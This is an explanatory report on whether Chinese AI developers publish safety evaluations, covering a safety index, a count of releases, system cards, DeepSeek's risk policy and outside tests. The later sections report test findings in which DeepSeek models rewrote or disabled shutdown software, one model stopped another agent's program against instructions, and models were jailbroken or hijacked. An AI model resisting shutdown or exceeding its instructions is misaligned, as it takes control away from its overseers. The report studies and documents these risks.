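# Do Chinese AI developers rarely publish safety evaluations?

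## What the claim says and where it comes from

The claim is that Chinese AI developers publish safety test results for few of the models they release, and that they publish less than the leading US laboratories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anyone can check this version of the claim by looking at what a company put online with a model. Researchers, journalists and the compilers of safety indexes have made several versions of it, some much stronger.

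The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Zhipu (a Beijing company also called Z.ai, which makes GLM), Moonshot (which makes Kimi), and the internet companies Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. MiniMax and StepFun are smaller. Many of their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run or modify the model. Disclosure probably matters more for these models. A company can put filters around a model it runs on its own servers and change them later, but someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters and has only the published tests to judge it by.

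### What a developer can publish

A safety evaluation tests a model for harmful output, resistance to misuse, dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. In the simplest kind, a tester asks the model for things it should refuse and counts the refusals. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Here the tester wants the model to do its best, because a refusal hides what it can do.

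A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report how it tested the model for safety and what it found. Shorter versions are often called "model cards". The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes system cards as formal documents that cover everything from a system's autonomy and behaviour to analyses of real-world risk. A card from one of the leading US laboratories typically reports how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well the refusals hold up against "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around them. It also covers the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, and signs that it deceives its users or resists control. It usually includes outside testers' findings and the company's reasons for judging the model fit for release.

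Testing can delay a model's public release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners". The US government had asked for the delay to allow time for capability assessments, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

Many developers also publish a technical report, which explains how they built a model and how it scored on mathematics, coding and reasoning. Some of these reports have a section on safety, but those that give only capability scores don't show whether the model would help with an attack. This often causes confusion about Chinese developers, since a company can be very open about its engineering and still publish nothing on safety.

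A safety framework is a published, company-wide policy saying which severe risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had such frameworks by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled within the year. The frameworks describe tests and precautions that developers "intend to implement", so they are promises about future models, whereas a system card records what happened with a particular one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

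Most of the industry falls short of the standard set by the three laboratories in the comparison. The University of Cambridge's figures cover 30 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), built mainly in the United States and China. Only four of the agents had a published system card of their own. For 25 there were no published internal safety results, and for 23 there was no published data from testing by outside organizations. An agent may run on a model that has its own card, so these counts probably make the industry look somewhat more secretive than it is. Even so, many developers outside China also publish no safety results.

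### Testing, publishing and being safe

The lack of published safety evaluations does not mean that Chinese developers don't test their models or that the models are unsafe, though people often draw both conclusions.

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety test results for only 31 of 857 Chinese model releases. SemiAnalysis acknowledged that the companies could have tested in private. There are good reasons to think at least some did. One is that Chinese rules require a company to submit a safety assessment to regulators before it offers a generative AI service to the public.

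Results from outside testing are not always published in full either. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tests Chinese models and invites companies to register for its assessments. It anonymised most of its 2025 results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT also tested 15 coding models, including models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The public can learn something about Chinese models as a group from anonymised results, but they are of little use to someone choosing between two models.

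The conclusion that the models are unsafe needs separate evidence. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that advanced Chinese AI poses "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security". It points to at least seven developers that release formidable systems with open weights. The argument is about what the models can do and who can get them. It could be right even if every Chinese developer published a detailed system card, and a shortage of system cards does little to support it.

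DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, to evaluate its V4 Pro 0813 model. Concordia AI published the results in November 2026 as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. It tested the model for risks in five areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In all five, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open-weight and proprietary models.

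When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, however, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. In tests without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off, compared with 12 percent with guardrails. Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown figures because the model often appeared to recognise that it was in a test. This Chinese model has published results from an outside tester, but its safety still depends heavily on who runs it and with what protections.

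### Concordia AI's reports

Concordia, which describes itself as a social enterprise working on AI safety and governance, also produced much of the early evidence for the claim. Since October 2023 it has published a series of reports called *The State of AI Safety in China*. The first came out shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with other attendees. Concordia later briefed Google DeepMind, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, among others. Its account of Chinese practice therefore reached many of the people who discuss the subject in English.

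The second edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024), in *The State of AI Safety in China*, has the most to say about what individual developers disclosed. It covers the half-year to May 2024, when three more laboratories had described safety measures for models they released:

- Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, said it had trained its InternLM2 model in a new way to reduce "reward hacking", where a model learns to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. Its report gave no measure of whether this had worked, and no results on safety benchmarks.
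- Zhipu published a paper on training its ChatGLM models with human feedback. Its idea of safety covered harmful, toxic and controversial content.
- DeepSeek's paper on its V2 model named alignment with human values as the ultimate goal, but discussed no tests against safety benchmarks.

None of the three reported testing for what Zhou and colleagues call frontier risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. A lack of available tests probably doesn't explain this, at least in Shanghai. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab had published their own benchmark, SALAD-Bench, with more than 200 questions on subjects that included biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and writing malware.

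Other companies' disclosures are harder to classify. Alibaba and Tencent published long papers on the risks of advanced AI and how to govern them, and Baidu's security team wrote about red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weak points. Ant Group, a financial technology company, said that nearly 20 percent of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. Zhou and colleagues could not verify that figure, and they called the companies' internal practices "largely a black box". A paper about risk in general shows that somebody at the company has thought about the problem, but it contains no results for any model.

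This is decent evidence for part of the claim. Zhou and colleagues read the developers' own papers and said what was missing from each. But they looked at only a handful of laboratories and made no matching comparison between these model releases and US ones, so the edition cannot show that Chinese developers published less. Their standard was also narrow. A developer that tested only for toxic content would have run a safety evaluation in the ordinary sense but would not have met Concordia's standard. The Chinese term for AI safety adds to the confusion because it also covers AI security, meaning the protection of AI systems from attack.

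The edition goes further than its evidence in one place, where it concludes that the three laboratories "appear to have taken little action on frontier AI safety". They may well have taken little, but Zhou and colleagues had only what the laboratories chose to publish.

Further editions followed in 2025 and July 2026, the latter announced in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter. The latest edition describes a growing field of research. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). It identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. These numbers are compatible with the claim about developers, since a university group can publish a paper on how to test for deception while a company releases a model without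 reporting any such tests.

Concordia has close ties to the industry it describes. In the 2024 edition, it disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said the work was unrelated to the report. It also held a post on the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which later issued the Chinese companies' safety commitments. For the 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and could not revise or veto the findings. The 2024 edition was plainly critical of the companies' disclosure, which makes these ties less worrying and the report easier to believe.

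### What the developers promised

Some Chinese developers had by then made public promises on safety. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a US group that evaluates AI models. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments, which were voluntary. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen. MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, joined afterwards.

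Each signatory of the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and commit the company not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. Signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase the risks or reveal sensitive commercial information. The commitments did not require a system card for every model, so a company could keep them and still release a model without detailed test results.

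DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent never signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, they were among 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments released by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. These closely mirrored the Seoul text, according to AI Frontiers' 2025 commentary *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a version with slightly more on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks appeared under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutions that serves as the country's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. DeepSeek, one of China's most prominent developers, did not sign the updated version, but this is not evidence that it had stopped testing.

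AI Frontiers reported in the same commentary that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance in the rest of the world was "patchy". METR's list of companies with published frameworks supports this. By December 2025 it included twelve companies, all of them among the seventeen non-Chinese signatories. None of the three Chinese signatories was on the list, and the missing non-Chinese signatories included IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung.

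The difference is large, but three companies are a small sample, and most of the big Chinese developers had never made the Seoul promise. DeepSeek published a risk policy in December 2026, even though it had not made the promise.

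## What safety indexes and a count of releases found

Most recent versions of the claim rest on two sources. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, examines a few AI companies in depth and grades them on safety about twice a year. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the 3.6 percent figure, did a count of many model releases using a single criterion. Because the methods differ, so do most of their weaknesses.

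### How the index works

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from company documents, outside benchmarks and news reports. They also send each company a 35-question survey about matters companies seldom publish, such as rules for whistleblowers and dealings with outside testers. They stopped collecting evidence for this edition on June 3, 2026.

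A panel of seven experts then grades the companies. It includes Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing. Each reviewer marks only the domains in their own field and decides how much each indicator should count. The institute averages the reviewers' marks in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. It uses the American grade scale, on which a B is worth 3, a C 2 and a D 1. Reviewers grade against a fixed standard of good practice and do not rank the companies against each other, so all nine could fail.

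Letting experts decide how to weight the indicators makes sense when the indicators are as different as a bug bounty and a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons. But outsiders can't recalculate a grade from the evidence. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed on a D or was split.

The index has graded only three Chinese companies: Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba (through its cloud division). It has not graded Moonshot, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax or StepFun. The institute chose companies partly by their April 2026 standing on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it in for one more edition because of its continued research.

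### The Chinese companies' grades

In the Summer 2025 edition, Zhipu and DeepSeek both received an F. In Winter 2025 both rose to a D, and Alibaba entered with a D-. In Summer 2026 Zhipu fell to a D-, DeepSeek fell back to an F, and Alibaba stayed at a D-. The table gives the Summer 2026 results, with the three domains most relevant to the claim.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing | Current Harms |
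|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Zhipu | China | D- (0.88) | F | D | C- |
| Alibaba | China | D- (0.87) | F | D | C- |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | D- | F |

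The drop in scores between the last two editions is weak evidence that Chinese companies became less open. OpenAI's and xAI's scores also fell, the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new member joined the panel. A small difference in score can also change the letter grade. The cut-off for a D- appears to be 0.7, which xAI missed by 0.05.

Risk Assessment is the domain most relevant to the claim. It covers whether a company tests its current flagship models for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to draw those capabilities out, and whether outsiders test the models before release or review the company's own tests. All three Chinese companies received an F. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented processes, including tests on versions of their models trained to be helpful without the usual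 refusals. Meta was somewhat weaker, and the reviewers found little substantive work to assess at the other companies.

Even the leaders earned only a C+. None of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment on whether people get further towards causing harm with a model's help than without it. Almost none had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. The three US laboratories published considerably more than the Chinese companies, but much of it described tests they had run themselves.

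Despite its name, the Information Sharing domain is a poorer guide. None of its ten indicators directly measures whether a company published safety results for a particular model. They include whether the company discloses the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, reports serious incidents to governments, or signed the Seoul commitments and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Another is whether it answered the institute's own survey, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company that did. A company could publish excellent test results for every model and still score badly here. Some of the indicators are also open to the objection that the index rewards Western habits of disclosure.

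Answering the survey seems to have made little difference to Zhipu's overall position. It finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which did not reply.

The reviewers credited Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers, building some safety research into its products, and having some means of responding to incidents. They credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendencies towards misaligned behaviour, and with having safety staff both in the Qwen team and in the wider company. The index listed no progress for DeepSeek.

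None of the three had published a safety framework by the cut-off. Zhipu and Alibaba still got a D- in that domain, partly because they had dedicated safety teams and had signed voluntary commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic". DeepSeek got an F, and its risk policy of December 2026 came too late to count.

### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis published its study on October 8, 2026. It covers 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The nine companies are the three developers with grades in the index and the six missing from it.

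A release counted as having a disclosure if someone had published a specific result for that named model on harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. ПРАЙМ's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the Reuters report on the study, quotes this definition. A single toxicity score would be enough, but a general paper on safety would not count, and neither would a result that SemiAnalysis could not match to a particular model.

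The 857 releases divided as follows:

- 31 had a published result (3.6 percent).
- 10 had a claim about safety testing but no figures.
- 3 had a mention only in press or investor accounts.
- 813 had nothing (94.9 percent).

Nine releases, or 1.1 percent, had a result available at or before launch. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on a Russian security news site, adds that another 16 got their results after launch. The median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. By then, people may already have downloaded and modified an open-weight model.

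The nine early disclosures also covered fairly little. Four described the model's behavior on safety tests, and three included checks of its abilities in cyberattacks or biology, according to Antipov. So at least two covered neither. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper dangerous-capability evaluation.

ПРАЙМ also relays a stronger finding, that as of September no major Chinese developer had released a frontier model with published tests covering cyber risks, biological risks and loss of control together. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, published in November, covers all three. Adding it would bring the total to at most 32 releases, or 3.7 percent. Even a real change in what companies do with their newest models would barely change this percentage, because it also counts more than 800 older releases.

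### Does the denominator distort the result?

The 3.6 percent figure has a questionable denominator. Its 857 releases include the many sizes and variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, each of which SemiAnalysis counted separately. By this method, a company that tested its largest model thoroughly and published the results, but released nine smaller versions without published results, would score 10 percent, though most people would rate it higher.

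Excluding Alibaba hardly changes the overall figure. The company accounts for 238 of the releases, of which 7 (2.9 percent) had a published result. Of the remaining 619 releases, 24 (3.9 percent) had one.

This check accounts for Alibaba's share of the sample, but other companies release variants too. Suppose, more generously, that only one release in five was a substantially new model, and that all 31 published results belonged to those models. About 18 percent of them would then have a published result, and about 5 percent would have had one at launch. Nobody has measured these shares, but the illustration suggests that sensible changes to the denominator could multiply the headline figure several times and still leave most important releases without published results.

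The count also gives a single percentage for nearly six years, which can't show whether disclosure was improving. Hardly anyone in the industry published a system card in 2021, so it is a little unfair to mark a Chinese model from that year as missing one.

The figures for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, help with both objections. These models are mostly recent and include many of the companies' most capable systems. Antipov reports that 93 percent of them had no published safety results and calls this the most noticeable gap, although the rate for the whole sample was slightly worse, at more than 96 percent. Old releases and minor variants therefore cannot explain most of the shortfall.

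The index supports the same conclusion. It gave all three Chinese companies an F in Risk Assessment, a domain that covers current flagship models and so is not affected by small variants or releases from 2021.

### The comparison with US and European companies

All 857 releases came from Chinese companies. According to ПРАЙМ, SemiAnalysis contrasted these companies with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which do publish dangerous-capability evaluations. But there is no matching percentage for those three, so the study alone cannot measure a gap between the countries. The same counting rules would probably produce some poor results for US companies too. Google, for instance, publishes its open-weight Gemma models in many sizes and versions, and each would count separately.

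Leading US laboratories have also published safety documents late, or not at all, for important models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later, which is roughly the median delay among the late Chinese disclosures.

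These cases show that US companies don't always publish on time, but they are weaker evidence that the two countries are alike. Google and xAI did eventually publish, and OpenAI had to explain the missing card because people had come to expect one. The Chinese releases normally had no results.

The index is a more direct comparison because it applies the same indicators to every company. The Future of Life Institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", and points out that one company from each of the United States, China and Europe failed. The French developer Mistral came last.

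The three Chinese companies average 0.74, almost the same as the 0.77 average for Meta, xAI and Mistral, the three companies from outside China that are not among the leaders. On Information Sharing, xAI has the same grade as Zhipu and Alibaba, and Mistral has the same grade as DeepSeek. The two groups differ a little more on Risk Assessment, where Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while Mistral and all three Chinese companies failed.

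The large gap is between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which average 2.32, and the other companies in the index. This supports the claim when it compares Chinese developers with those three, but gives much less support to the idea that US companies in general are open and Chinese companies in general are secretive. The index includes only three Chinese companies and one European company, so even the narrower comparison depends on a few organisations whose practices could change quickly.

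### Disclosure and actual practice

Companies may test privately, which limits what can be concluded from the grades as much as from the count. The Future of Life Institute lists this limitation, noting that because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation.

The index can also overrate a laboratory. The institute cannot check most of what companies report and has to assume that it is true, so a laboratory that publishes a long system card gets credit for tests that nobody outside has repeated. If some of those tests were poor, its score would be too high, and the gap with a competitor that publishes nothing would look wider than it is.

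The Current Harms domain depends least on what companies choose to reveal. Much of it comes from benchmarks that outsiders run on the models, including two from Stanford University and a set from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Zhipu and Alibaba each got a C- in this domain, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D-. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected.

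The gap in Current Harms is much smaller than the one in Risk Assessment, though the two domains are not perfectly comparable. Current Harms also covers lawsuits, safety incidents, privacy and military contracts, which lowered several US companies' scores for reasons that have little to do with their models' test results. The institute treats benchmark performance as a minimum standard, since a model can pass and still do serious harm in use.

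DeepSeek did much worse than the other two Chinese companies on the benchmarks and got a D- in this domain. All three published little about dangerous capabilities and got an F for Risk Assessment, so those grades don't show which company's models behaved better when outsiders tested them.

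## Safety results that have been published

Chinese developers have published safety results for a few of their models, and these vary widely in coverage and timing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is a useful standard for comparison. The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the biological risk tests in the card, which include long written questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, troubleshooting in virology, and questions about practical laboratory knowledge that people usually learn by experience. OpenAI ran the final rounds of testing on the version of the model it released. It treated GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its safety framework, so readers can see how the tests affected the company's decision.

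### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's January 2024 paper on an early model, DeepSeek LLM 67B, included a safety evaluation. It gave results on about 2,400 expert-written test questions and a score on Do-Not-Answer, a public set of requests that a model should refuse. The December 2024 technical report on V3 explains in detail how the company built the model and gives its scores in knowledge, mathematics and coding. DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, in January 2025. Its researchers published a paper on R1 in *Nature* that September, with a safety evaluation in the supplementary material. They tested R1 for harmful output and resistance to jailbreaks. They rated its built-in safety as moderate, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that it did better with DeepSeek's filters running.

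The R1 paper included a proper safety evaluation with figures, but it didn't test how much R1 could help someone make a biological weapon. It also came out 240 days after the model's release, and anyone who had downloaded the weights was running the model without the filters. Under SemiAnalysis's definition, the paper should count as a disclosure, though a late one, because it gives specific results for a named model.

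DeepSeek did not report safety testing for every model it released after the R1 paper. The system card for V3.2, released in December 2025, did not mention any safety testing before release, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Transformer wrote that DeepSeek "does not appear to have conducted any predeployment safety testing", but accepted that the company might have tested the model and kept the results private.

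DeepSeek's fullest disclosure so far is the assessment of V4 Pro 0813 that it commissioned from Concordia AI. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released the model on August 13, 2026, and that Concordia published its results on November 25. Concordia's testing was "black-box", meaning it could send prompts and read the answers but could not examine the model's inner workings. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Concordia found gains in safety but also safeguards that users could get around. The assessment covers many of the subjects of a full system card, but it came more than three months after the release. Because Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, the assessment also doesn't explain why DeepSeek had thought the model fit to release in August.

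### DeepSeek's risk policy

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will manage severe risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. 程 (2026), in the Chinese technology news report *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, writes that for each area DeepSeek will ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

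DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models from other companies, and places it in one of three tiers. It does this separately for each area because a model that is behind overall could still be among the most dangerous in one of them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

| Tier | The model's position in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
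|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to the "red lines"; protections, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without guardrails; consideration of a phased release; the review committee's approval |
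| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | An analysis showing, in an internal record, that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines; the review committee's approval |

The red lines are levels of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company promises not to release a model if its remaining risk is unacceptable.

A model approved for use on DeepSeek's own website needs a second approval before the company can release its weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business news report, adds that before DeepSeek releases any model's weights, it will test the model in all four areas without its server-side guardrails. This is sensible, since the guardrails don't come with the weights.

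DeepSeek's review committee, which the company calls an ethics committee, must have at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice chairpersons. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), its members come from the company's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that release them, but all of these teams, like the committee's regular members, work for DeepSeek.

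One weakness is that the tiers depend on what other companies release. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is better at hacking than any open-weight model, which puts it in L2. If a competitor then releases the weights of a model that is better still at hacking, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 in that area and no longer needs the committee's approval, though it is as dangerous as before. The rationale is that another model adds little risk if criminals can already download a more dangerous one, but many small additions can add up. DeepSeek seems to have considered this, because its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, according to 程.

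DeepSeek's policy contains no safety score for any model. It also relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses for L3 models, as ChinaTechNews points out. 刘 cautions that it is not yet clear whether companies will follow their own safety policies when these conflict with their commercial interests.

DeepSeek's most important promise for disclosure is that each future model card will name the risk areas the company assessed, summarise the results (including those from outside testers), and give the reasons for the release. If the company does this, its cards will be much closer to those of the leading US laboratories. Outsiders can check whether it has kept the promise as soon as the next model comes out.

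### Zhipu

Zhipu has published a safety result for at least one model every year since 2022. Its 2022 paper on GLM-130B, for instance, reported tests for social bias and toxic text. This record is longer than DeepSeek's, but it doesn't cover every important model. When Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results of its own on cyber capabilities, attacks that hijack AI agents, or safeguards against misuse, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

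Zhipu published more two months later, when it released scores for GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn vulnerabilities into working attacks, it came third among the models Zhipu tested, behind those two models.

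Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks. They can also withdraw access later, which Zhipu cannot do once people have the weights.

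Zhipu published the hacking scores before it released the weights, and they measure an ability that could do serious harm. But benchmark scores are only a small part of a full system card. They don't show how often the model refuses a criminal's request or how Zhipu decided that two weeks were enough. Zhipu also had a commercial reason to publish a high hacking score, since it helps advertise the model to companies that might buy it to secure their software. A developer has less to gain from publishing a poor refusal rate.

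### Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor.

These figures are unusually useful because they show both how much a safety measure achieved and how much ability the model lost as a result. The measure achieved fairly little, since the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. It does suit an open-weight model because a user can't simply switch it off like a filter, though someone with enough skill and data could train the missing knowledge back in. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, so people could see the figures before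 they downloaded the model. However, the figures cover only one kind of risk and were published too late to be included in SemiAnalysis's count.

Alibaba's best-regarded disclosure, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers credited, covers misaligned behaviour, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developer's or user's intentions. Leading US laboratories cover this in their system cards, and simpler tests of refusals do not detect it. But the reviewers were comparing Alibaba with its peers, and the company has published safety results for very few of its models.

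The documents that Zhipu and MiniMax published when they sold shares are another kind of evidence. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026, the first major Chinese AI developer to do so, according to CAISI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes the two companies' listing documents as a new source on "AI safety narratives" inside Chinese developers. Companies have a legal reason to be careful about what they tell investors, so these documents may be more reliable than a press release. But the documents describe how a company sees its risks, so someone deciding whether to use a particular model still needs that model's test results.

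### Tests by Chinese institutions

Outside testers have supplied some of the missing results. In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia published a risk management framework and a technical report applying it to about 20 Chinese and Western models. The report sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and deception. No model reached a red zone, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, described the assessment as thorough and its results as similar to those of Western laboratories. DeepSeek's policy refers to the red lines in the framework's second version.

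Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models independently and publishes regular updates that can reveal trends a single system card cannot. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, its risk indices had risen several-fold, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

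Concordia now has a large role in the evidence on Chinese models. It helped write the framework that DeepSeek draws on, was paid to test DeepSeek's model, and runs the platform. A mistake in its methods could affect several sources at once, so it helps that other organisations have also run tests.

In July 2025 CAICT, the state think tank, released evaluations of 15 models from three of the main developers: two DeepSeek models, nine of Alibaba's Qwen models and four of Zhipu's GLM models. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The ratings are anonymous, so the two high-risk models could have come from any of the three companies.

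CAICT named DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, which found that 6 percent of the model's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. This result mainly concerns content. The benchmark CAICT released in February 2026 adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the benchmark, and it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results.

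In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of whether an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. This fell to 2 percent when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

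The large fall suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task rather than to stay on. This is somewhat reassuring, but an operator might not think to give the instruction. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, even though Fangcun had told it not to interfere. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several of Fangcun's tests.

Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, and it tested the model through the public interface. It published its results within two weeks of the model's release. A small group can evidently produce useful results quickly without the developer's help.

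### Tests by the US government

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

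GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack on software and did not state a malicious purpose. So an attacker may only have to leave out the reason for the request. The model also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

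In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. None of the publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2 in CAISI's assessment, and the model appeared to withstand tailored attacks better than other open-weight models, though not as well as the closed US models. CAISI is part of the US government, which regards Chinese AI as a competitor, so findings in a Chinese model's favour make the assessment more credible.

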